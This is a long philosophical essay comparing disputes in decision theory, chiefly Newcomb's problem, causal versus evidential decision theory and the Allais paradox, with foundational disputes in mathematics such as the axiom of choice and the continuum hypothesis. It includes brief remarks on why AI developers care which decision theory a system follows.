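# Whether decision theory can be settled the way mathematics settles its questions

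## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

Mathematicians usually settle a disagreement about a proof when somebody finds the gap in the argument or fills it, but their disagreements about axioms, the assumptions from which proofs start, can last a hundred years or more. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which rule for choosing is correct, and much of their debate concerns a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), there is still no consensus after decades of debate.

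If the dispute in decision theory is like a mathematical dispute over a proof, more patient or more intelligent reasoners should be able to settle it. If it is like one over an axiom, they could understand each other perfectly, make no mistakes, and still disagree.

### Proofs, axioms and what lies beyond them

In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane defines a proof as an argument that convinces experts that a formal proof exists. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences ending in the claim to be proved, where each sentence is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People rarely write these lists out, since for mainstream theorems they are typically too long for a person to take in. But they give disputes over a proof a definite subject, because a given step either follows or does not. Nobody has yet shown, for example, that infinitely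 many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, but mathematicians agree that a proof would settle the question.

In his *Research Statement*, the set theorist Peter Koellner (2022) describes how people keep asking for justification until they reach principles that have no more fundamental justification, and adopt these as axioms. One can always derive an axiom from something else, but that would then need support.

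In algebra, a group is a set with an operation that meets a short list of conditions. One may add the condition that order makes no difference, so that a·b = b·a. This condition holds of some groups and not others, so it would be odd to argue about whether it is true. Clarke-Doane calls such axioms "structural". A foundational axiom, by contrast, is meant to be true of a subject, such as numbers or sets. Take the claim that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Either 0 = 1 can be derived from those axioms or it can't, and the answer does not seem to depend on which arithmetic one prefers to discuss. Much of the argument about decision theory comes down to whether its basic principles are like the condition on groups or like the claim about arithmetic.

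The standard foundational axioms for mathematics are the axioms of set theory known as ZFC, which consist of the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms (ZF) and the axiom of choice. The ZF axioms include the claims that two sets with the same members are the same set and that an infinite set exists. Mathematicians can restate the claims of every other branch of mathematics as claims about sets, so ZFC serves as a common starting point for nearly all of it.

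ZFC does not settle every question that can be stated in its language. A statement is independent of the axioms if they neither prove nor refute it, assuming they are consistent. (The independence condition on preferences in decision theory is unrelated.) Mathematicians show independence using relative consistency results, which establish that adding an axiom creates no contradiction unless one was already there. These results have to be conditional because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel also showed that if ZF is consistent, it remains so when both the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are added. Paul Cohen later proved corresponding results for the negation of each.

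These are theorems, and people on every side of the foundational disputes accept them. They establish that either answer is as safe to add to the existing axioms as the other. As for which answer is true, they establish only that no proof from those axioms can settle it.

### Four disputes about foundations

The axiom of choice says that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. This sounds obvious, and for finite collections it needs no axiom. Bertrand Russell's example, in the version on the mathematician Eric Schechter's web page about the axiom, shows why infinite collections can be different. Picking one shoe from each of infinitely many pairs needs no axiom because one can take every left shoe, as *Equivalents of a Failure of the Axiom of Choice* explains in its own version of the example. The two socks in a pair look the same, so there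 is no such rule for socks, and only the axiom guarantees that a selection exists.

Given the other axioms, the axiom of choice is equivalent to the claim that the members of any set can be ordered so that every non-empty subset has a first member. This applies even to the real numbers, the points on a continuous line. Yet Clarke-Doane notes that it is consistent with ZFC that no formula describes such an order for them. An axiom that implies the existence of something nobody may be able to describe is likely to attract argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) quotes a judgement that only Euclid's axiom of parallels has attracted more.

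The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over, and by this measure there are more real numbers than whole numbers. ZFC neither proves nor disproves the hypothesis.

A large cardinal axiom asserts the existence of infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. One of the smallest large cardinals is the "inaccessible" cardinal. If one assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, one can prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. Logicians therefore use these axioms to rank mathematical systems by strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes them as the canonical means of moving from weaker systems to stronger ones. Gödel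 suggested that they might also decide the continuum hypothesis, but Radek Honzik's *Large cardinals and the Continuum Hypothesis* reports that virtually all the large cardinals defined so far leave it undecided.

Constructivism is the view that proving something exists requires showing how to construct it. Constructivists therefore do not accept an argument that only derives a contradiction from the assumption that no such thing exists. This restricts the logic a proof may use, so people who disagree about foundations can also disagree about whether a particular argument proves its conclusion.

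### Newcomb's problem

Nozick published the following puzzle, given here with the numbers from *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017). An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice and gone. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Should the agent take only the opaque box, or both?

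The figure of 99% is a convention. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no agreement in the literature about how accurate the predictor should be and cites several philosophers who use 90%. It sets aside the perfect predictor, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could be certain of facing one.

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two main rivals, share a good deal. Both belong to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry calls the orthodox view and which theorists commonly support by appeal to conditions on rational preference. One should choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability:

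value of act A = sum over states S of: P(S if A) × u(A and S)

Here S is a possible state of the world (the opaque box is full, or it is empty) and u is the value of the outcome, which can be measured in dollars. The difficulty is in the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry presents the issue as how to interpret the probability of a state if one performs an act.

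Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given the news that one has performed the act. This is the rule of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which Brad Armendt sets out in nearly these symbols:

EDT: V(A) = sum over S of: P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. One standard way to write it borrows the notation do(A), for an intervention that makes A happen and leaves in place everything that A does not cause:

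CDT: U(A) = sum over S of: P(S | do(A)) × u(A and S)

For EDT, taking one box is excellent evidence that the box is full, and taking two is excellent evidence that it is empty. The sums are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a wide margin. With these prizes, it would favour one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

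For CDT the contents of the box are already fixed, and no act available now can cause them to be different. Let p be the probability that the box is full. It has the same value in both sums:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever p is. If the agent thinks the opaque box is probably empty, with p at 1%, two boxes have an expected payoff of $11,000 and one box $10,000. With p at 99%, the amounts are $991,000 and $990,000.

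Both sides can accept each other's arithmetic. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives $990,000 and $11,000 as what followers of EDT and of CDT, respectively, can expect to win. A causal theorist can agree, but she will say that the one-boxers were offered better boxes and that each of them still gave up $1,000. The two sides disagree about which calculation an agent should act on, and neither calculation settles that.

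Policy-based theories evaluate decision procedures or policies rather than single acts. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, selects the best output for the agent's decision procedure, given that any copy or accurate model of that procedure will have a matching output. Updateless decision theory selects the best plan for what to do under each possible observation, as judged before the agent observes anything. Such a plan is called a policy.

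In the original problem, these theories agree with EDT on taking one box, since the predictor works from a model of the agent. They disagree with EDT when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees two full boxes already knows what they contain, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one, because agents disposed to take both will almost never find the second box full. To defend this recommendation, its proponents must say what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output from the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and name this as the theory's main drawback relative to CDT.

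The line between what experts can check and what they dispute is clear enough to build a test around. The research organisation Epoch AI describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses to measure how well language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. For 407 of the questions there is a correct answer, which a second specialist checked independently. The other 130, including whether to take one box, ask for the model's own attitude, and the scoring leaves them out because the benchmark treats them as having no objectively correct answer. The field remains split on whether to take one box, and a convinced causal theorist would say that the question does have a correct answer.

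### Why AI developers have a stake in the answer

It would be strange for a person to meet a near-infallible predictor, but AI systems are in a different position because developers routinely run many copies of one model. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who reason alike and must choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting because neither choice affects the other, so two followers of CDT get $1,000 each. EDT and functional decision theory recommend cooperating. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form.

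A developer might therefore want to know which theory a capable system ought to follow. One proposal is to leave that question to the system. In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control, the researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the AI take the action with the highest expected score, where an action's score is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Nobody has to define in advance what it means to evaluate an action's consequences, because that will be worked out during the reflection. Until then, the AI acts sensibly under its uncertainty about the result. Christiano sees one serious complication, which is that advanced systems may not be built as a single calculation over actions, and understanding how their parts produce goal-directed behaviour may require some decision theory after all. He considers this the best reason to study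 the subject now, though a weaker one than people often assume.

Deferring in this way is safer if reflection leads to the same answer from any starting point, because the first system's habits of reasoning then matter little as long as it reflects well. If the starting point shapes the answer, the developers have already made the choice, perhaps without noticing, by training the system as they did. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about handing such questions to AI, including Newcomb's problem, but allows that reflection may only make a set of beliefs more coherent without correcting a wrong starting point. In mathematics, two people who reason without error from the same consistent axioms cannot prove contradictory theorems, but people who start from different axioms can.

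Mathematicians and philosophers have taken four positions on foundational disputes that could carry over to decision theory. The first is acceptance through use. Schechter observes that most mathematicians outside logic and set theory accept the axiom of choice chiefly because it makes their work simpler, and a decision theory might win acceptance in the same way. The second is extrinsic justification, in which some set theorists argue for new axioms from the value of their consequences. A strong enough argument of this kind could in principle decide between CDT and its rivals. The third is pluralism, which holds that rival theories can each be correct and none is privileged, so the search for a winner is misconceived. The fourth is modelled on geometry, where a physicist chooses the geometry that suits the space she has to describe. On this view, one chooses a decision rule according to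 whether the world in question contains predictors and copies.

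## What mathematicians agree on and where agreement stops

Researchers who study how mathematicians judge proofs have found strong agreement, but it is based on less checking than an outsider might expect. The agreement is also narrower than it seems, because people can agree that a theorem follows from some axioms without agreeing that the axioms are true.

### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

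Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical arguments, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge those arguments differently.

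Five arguments is a small sample, and research papers are much harder to judge. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 reports by referees who had checked a paper's correctness. Editors usually ask only one referee to do this because it takes so long. Interviewees estimated eight to ten hours on average, and one recalled six weeks of doing nothing else. Many said they read closely only the steps that the argument depends on and pass over whatever seems plausible. They also tend to give an author with a good record the benefit of the doubt.

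Journals do not reliably certify what is true. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Agreement among mathematicians therefore has more to do with what happens once somebody raises a doubt. Referees seldom find an outright mistake, but they often find a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow. Usually the author fills it with a fuller explanation, and occasionally the referee realises that the step was fine all along. If the author cannot fill the gap, he may withdraw the paper. One interviewee withdrew a paper from a leading journal, *Inventiones*, after he spotted an error that the referee had missed. The theorem was correct, and somebody else proved it two years later.

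Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through the same process. Nick Katz, one of the referees, emailed Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had attended Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing it. Wiles later repaired the argument with Richard Taylor.

The process can also stall. Greiffenhagen found a few cases in which the author remained convinced, the referee did not, and neither could show the other was wrong. One editor asked several people for a quick opinion of a paper and got no replies. He eventually learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

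Wagner (2022), in *Mathematical consensus*, describes this back-and-forth as negotiation and points out that it can produce a new disagreement. After an author repairs a proof, people may disagree about whether the repaired version is effectively the same proof, and so about whether the original was valid.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is the best-known recent case of experts failing to agree. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a, b and c are whole numbers with no common factor and a + b = c, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Mochizuki released his papers in 2012. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected that a central step does not follow, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. The mathematician Avner Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, treat the case as still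 open and as a possible exception to the usual agreement about proofs. They quote the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who thinks it may be impossible to know whether Mochizuki's proof is correct. Mathematicians could in principle translate the proof into a formal language and have a computer check it, but they might still dispute whether the checked proof was the one Mochizuki had in mind.

Cases like this are rare now, but Wagner argues that they would have been less unusual in the past. In earlier European mathematics, and in other mathematical cultures, agreement about whether an argument was valid was substantially weaker than it is today, or people conceived of it differently. Agreement rose sharply around 1900. Mathematicians were then learning to state their axioms and rules of inference formally, which is the obvious explanation for the rise. But Wagner points out that they hardly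 ever write proofs in formal languages, so formalisation must have affected their practice less directly.

This history gives some hope that decision theory will become more settled, since a change in how mathematicians worked seems to have produced agreement that the subject alone had not. But they agreed about whether arguments are valid, and in the same period they began arguing about whether to accept the axiom of choice, soon after Zermelo introduced it in 1904.

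### What the agreement is about

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and no mathematician objects to his proof. Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, a commentary on a discussion of proof by the mathematician Emily Riehl, distinguishes three claims that mathematicians might be agreeing on:

1. Euclid's theorem is true.
2. The theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic.
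3. The theorem follows from those axioms if one reasons in classical logic.

Clarke-Doane thinks it would be bold to say that mathematicians agree on the theorem itself. Taken literally, the theorem means that infinitely many things of a certain kind exist, and it would be odd if mathematicians knew this about the world when physicists did not. Unless mathematicians specify a logic, agreeing that the theorem follows from the axioms would require them to agree on which logic is correct, and most have probably never taken a position on that. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54% of the philosophers who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned towards classical logic and 26% towards a non-classical one.

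That leaves the claim that names the logic. A constructivist can accept it without using classical logic herself, much as one can know the rules of a game one doesn't play. Clarke-Doane still sees room for dispute, because what follows in a given logic can depend on the logic one uses to check. For example, someone who doubts that extremely large numbers exist might deny that some extremely long string of symbols is a proof. He asks why such disputes are so rare, and argues that proof cannot be the explanation, since people must already agree about logic before a proof can settle anything between them.

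Causal and evidential decision theorists already agree about each other's calculations for Newcomb's problem, which show only what follows from a given rule. If Clarke-Doane is right, agreement in mathematics looks much like this.

### Why shared proofs do not bring shared axioms

Ash and Clarke-Doane ask how anyone could be justified in believing the axioms. The traditional answer is that axioms are self-evident. Bertrand Russell began with a similar view, hoping to derive mathematics from laws of logic that nobody could doubt. Then he found that a principle that seemed too obvious to question, that for every description there is a collection of the things that fit it, leads to a contradiction. He also needed axioms that almost nobody called self-evident, including the axiom that there are infinitely many things.

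Russell concluded in 1907 that people believe the axioms because they can see that the consequences are true. On this view, which Gödel also came to hold, mathematicians accept an axiom because it systematises their intuitions (the claims that strike them as true before they have a theory), much as physicists accept a law of nature because it systematises their observations. The axiom of choice implies that for any two infinite sets, either they have the same size or one is larger, which most people find plausible. It also implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. One can take this as a reason to reject the axiom or to distrust one's intuitions about space, depending on which makes one's beliefs more coherent.

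Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that axioms and laws of nature are supported in similar ways, but they argue that the data are different. Some physicists believe that a quarter of the universe is dark matter, while others would rather revise the laws of motion or gravity. The disagreement is large, but both groups accept the same measurements and can test their theories against them. Mathematics would be in the same position only if people with rival views about the axioms had the same intuitions.

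Mathematicians agree about proofs, but this does not show that they agree the axioms are true. Chess players can agree about which moves are legal without committing to any theory about the world. Most mathematicians likewise follow the rules they learned and put aside whether the axioms are true. This is reasonable, since they might never prove anything if they had to settle that first. Granville (2023), himself a mathematician, gives a similar picture in *Accepted proofs*, quoting the mathematician Peter Sarnak's saying, "we are working people". He reports that mathematicians broadly agree to begin with ZF, perhaps adding the axiom of choice, and that research mathematicians readily accept that one could begin elsewhere.

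To find out what people believe about the axioms, Ash and Clarke-Doane turn mainly to the few who think about foundations, and find that they disagree. The set theorist Ronald Jensen often discussed alternative set theories with mathematicians from other fields. They gave their opinions quickly and with great certainty, but their opinions differed. Jensen attributed such disagreements to "deeply rooted differences in mathematical taste".

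Others have doubted even basic arithmetic. Edward Nelson mistrusted the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. He thought this relied on a circular idea of number, one that defines numbers by properties that may themselves refer to all the numbers. Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor, so in his view the numbers do not go on for ever.

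Scientists disagree about some observations too. Two pathologists can look at the same biopsy and disagree about whether the cells are abnormal, but they can fall back on plainer descriptions, such as that a cell is not very circular. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that mathematicians have nothing similar to fall back on because no claim is safe from serious dispute. This seems too strong. One of their examples, the philosopher Mark Balaguer, says that "4 is even" is not true because there are no mathematical objects, but he doesn't claim to get a different answer when he divides 4 by 2. The doubts they quote from Nelson and Zeilberger are about the numbers in general, not about small sums. People may well share intuitions about particular calculations, though these would not be enough to decide between rival axioms about infinite sets.

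Philosophy may also have distorted the dissenters' intuitions. Nelson's doubts reflected a philosophical doctrine about which definitions are coherent, and people without such doctrines might agree. Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that nobody knows what intuitions people would have if they set all philosophy aside. Some disputes also seem to have little to do with philosophy. For instance, many set theorists find it pathological that a set could be a member of itself, while others see nothing wrong with it. In any case, intuitions vary whether or not theory has shaped them.

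Physicists disagree about foundations as well. Ash and Clarke-Doane cite an informal poll at a workshop on quantum mechanics, in which 13 experts voted for the Copenhagen interpretation, 8 for many worlds and 9 for others, while 18 chose none of these or were undecided. The rival camps all accept the same experimental results but disagree about what explains them.

Ash and Clarke-Doane's evidence for conflicting intuitions consists mostly of quotations, and they concede that people can disagree about axioms without having different intuitions. Two people might share all their intuitions and weigh them differently. But showing that this is the usual source of disagreement would take some argument, since the people Ash and Clarke-Doane quote often say that the other side's starting point does not seem true to them.

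### Whether it matters that dissenters are few

Very few mathematicians doubt induction, and one could dismiss those who do as being like people who hallucinate. Koellner notes that an axiom of determinacy, a proposed addition to ZFC, is widely accepted by set theorists who know the case for it. Ash and Clarke-Doane take him to be offering this acceptance as evidence.

Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that most mathematicians have adopted the standard axioms without examining them. The set theorist Donald Martin thinks that an individual's acceptance of an axiom often comes from "nothing more than knowing that it is a standard axiom". If so, a poll of all mathematicians would mostly measure what they learned as students. Ash and Clarke-Doane would instead poll the people who work on the disputed axioms. They expect that sceptics about the axiom of choice would not be a tiny minority in that group,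 though they offer no count. The result can depend on who is polled. In 1981 Keith Devlin, who favoured an axiom that limits how many sets there are, believed that most informed mathematicians agreed with him and most set theorists did not.

Dissenters in mathematics also differ from people with faulty senses. A colour-blind scientist knows she is colour-blind and does not think her colleagues are imagining the colours. Nelson was a fine mathematician, and he did not regard his own intuitions as defective.

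Even a fair poll would be weak evidence without some reason to expect true intuitions to be popular. Evolution gives us a reason to expect that people can usually see what is in front of them, but no obvious reason to expect them to be reliable about infinite sets. Ash and Clarke-Doane suspect that mathematical intuitions often depend on where people studied and with whom. They ask whether Koellner, who was a student of Hugh Woodin, the most prominent advocate of the determinacy axiom, would have the same intuitions if he had studied with Jensen.

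This worry also applies to decision theory, though perhaps less strongly. Evolution presumably shaped how people make ordinary choices, so their intuitions about those choices may be somewhat reliable. But it did not prepare them for a nearly infallible predictor, because their ancestors never faced one.

### What philosophers said in 2020

The PhilPapers survey covered both the continuum hypothesis and Newcomb's problem. The organisers invited philosophy faculty in six English-speaking countries, along with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 people completed the survey. They did not poll mathematicians. PhilPapers reports these answers, where each percentage is of those who gave a view and includes people who only leaned towards it:

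| Question | Answers | Gave a view | Skipped it or did not know the issue well enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the continuum hypothesis have a determinate truth-value? | Determinate 38%, indeterminate 29%, other 34% | 478 | 632 |
| Newcomb's problem: one box or two? | One box 31%, two boxes 39%, other 31% | 1,071 | 714 |

The percentages are similar, but the questions differ. On the continuum hypothesis, respondents said whether there is a fact to be discovered, and they could say yes without having any idea whether the hypothesis is true. On Newcomb's problem, they said what to choose. The survey did not ask whether Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, which would have been a closer match, so we cannot use the figures to judge which dispute is deeper. They do show that philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer at all, which is a serious obstacle to treating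 it as an ordinary open problem.

Specialists in decision theory are much less evenly split on Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that of 48 specialists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The group is small, but the margin is wide enough that a causal theorist could reasonably cite it. Examining the standard answer is part of these specialists' job, so they cannot be dismissed as having accepted it without thought. But they may have learned it from their teachers, or people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field. The survey results cannot distinguish these explanations from the possibility that careful study leads people to favour two boxes. The post's author, who favours one box, saw the same majority and concluded that the specialists were "astonishingly wrong".

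## Which parts of decision theory are theorems and which are assumptions

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree sharply about Newcomb's problem, but they accept the same mathematics. The central results of their field are representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising an expected value. Proof can settle whether such a theorem is correct, but not whether a rational person has to meet its conditions or how she should work out what would follow from her acts. Most disputes in decision theory are about one of these last two questions.

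### What the representation theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose prizes come with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions on a person's preferences between them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
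- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B in her eyes.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when the same third prospect is mixed into both. A lottery that yields B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

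Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences meet all four if and only if each prize can be given a number, its utility, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Suppose she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, then Bangkok must have utility 4.

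Since the theorem works in both directions, anyone whose preferences between lotteries do not fit expected utility must violate at least one of its conditions. Philosophers have argued about all of them. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, then B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A ends up where she started with less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend, because it is not obvious that a rational person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death for $10, though they would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

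Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. It starts from a person's preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage extended this idea to everything she is uncertain about. If her preferences meet his conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one set of utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, for which she maximises expected utility. Savage replaces independence with the sure-thing principle, under which a person comparing two acts should ignore any states in which both have the same outcome. The theorem also requires her to have preferences about acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a wet stroll whether or not it rains.

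Savage's formula gives each state a single probability, whatever the agent does. Jeffrey's theory, the standard version of EDT, lets a state's probability vary with the agent's act. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, counts this as an advantage. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and Joyce thinks Bolker's theorem has almost none of the defects of Savage's. But the philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, points out that preferences constrain the utilities less in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's.

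For a long time this seemed to favour EDT, because in Joyce's view CDT had no adequate theorem of its own. He tried to remove that advantage in another chapter of the same book, *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His theorem is about an abstract theory with two basic notions, probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition. The theory becomes EDT if supposing an act means learning that one has performed it, and CDT if it means supposing that one brings the act about. Joyce concludes that, with some qualifications, the theorem can serve as a foundation for both.

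A representation theorem could have favoured one theory if the other had needed much stranger conditions. But the two theories share a foundation, so that argument is unavailable, and the theorem doesn't determine which kind of supposition to use.

Buchak explains that the theorems change what a defender of expected utility has to argue. Instead of arguing directly that averages are what matter, the defender can argue that rational people's preferences meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem then shows that those preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Economists often use the theorems for a more modest purpose. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, treat them as ways to predict and understand how people choose, and for that purpose a condition can be useful without being a requirement of reason.

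### The Allais problem

The economist Maurice Allais found the most famous difficulty for the independence condition on preferences in the early 1950s. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
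| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because they would rather have a guaranteed $1 million than take even a 1% risk of leaving with nothing. Most also prefer C to D. They will probably leave with nothing either way, so they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million.

Within each choice, the last column makes no difference. If one covers it up, A looks the same as D, and B the same as C. So anyone who prefers A to B ought, by independence, to prefer D to C. One can check this by subtraction, writing u0, u1 and u5 for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires:

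u1 > 0.01 × u0 + 0.89 × u1 + 0.10 × u5

Taking 0.89 × u1 from both sides leaves:

0.11 × u1 > 0.01 × u0 + 0.10 × u5

Preferring C to D requires:

0.90 × u0 + 0.10 × u5 > 0.89 × u0 + 0.11 × u1

Taking 0.89 × u0 from both sides leaves:

0.01 × u0 + 0.10 × u5 > 0.11 × u1

The two results contradict each other, so no utilities fit both preferences, however little someone cares about the fourth or fifth million. Nobody disputes the subtraction, but one can conclude either that most people are irrational here or that independence is too strict a requirement.

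Buchak draws the second conclusion. She compares two people who would both rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, while Bob values every dollar equally. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. Buchak thinks this is right about Alice but wrong about Bob, who cares about how the possible results are spread out. In her view, a rational person decides for herself what she wants, what she believes, and how far to favor a good guaranteed minimum over the chance of something better. Expected utility theory allows only one answer to the third question.

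Her alternative adds a function r, which measures how much weight a person gives to a chance p of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes:

value = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better − utility of the worse)

With more outcomes, one adds a term for each step up the scale, using the probability of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². If the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the Allais gambles come out as follows:

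- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

So A beats B and C beats D, as most people think they should. For this person, raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% matters over nine times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. Buchak also has a representation theorem, which recovers a person's probabilities, utilities and r from their preferences. Having such a theorem therefore doesn't favour expected utility over Buchak's theory, just as it doesn't favour EDT over CDT.

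She also has evidence from smaller bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one no matter how much they could win.

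Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, reply that Buchak's theory does not deliver the Allais pattern when applied properly. Lumping several outcomes together leaves expected utility unchanged, but it changes the answer in Buchak's theory because it changes how spread out the outcomes are. Buchak accepts that each outcome must therefore include everything the person cares about. But a certain million dollars is not a certain outcome in that sense, because the winner might fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of ways life might go, centred on the prize's old utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², B is now better than A, by 0.900 to 0.887, and C is still better than D, which matches the preferences of someone who maximises expected utility.

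They can recover the usual pattern by narrowing the curves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, r(p) = p^2.05 is enough. But they think this would require absurd confidence that bad luck will not cancel out the million. They allow that Buchak might let people decide for themselves how much detail matters, though this fits poorly with her insistence on complete descriptions. Their objection is to her explanation of the pattern, so someone could accept it and still think that preferring A and C is not irrational.

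Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, criticizes the preferences themselves. People who violate the sure-thing principle can end up following a plan when another available plan would have turned out better in every state of the world. Suppose the cautious person above will receive $1 million if the ticket is between 12 and 100. If it is between 1 and 11, she may choose between $1 million and the gamble in B, which by then has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million. At that point she will gamble, since the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth only 1. Before the draw, she can foresee this choice, so she knows she faces B, which is worth 0.9901, slightly less than a guaranteed million. She would therefore pay a small fee in advance to guarantee the million, even though she could get it for free by choosing it when the time came.

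This looks bad, but it is decisive only if a rational person must treat taking the million as an available plan even when she knows she will not carry it out. A defender of the Allais pattern might deny that, or might say that she should make the plan and stick to it. Buchak maintains that her original claims stand, but grants that her critics have shown that her theory has some drawbacks.

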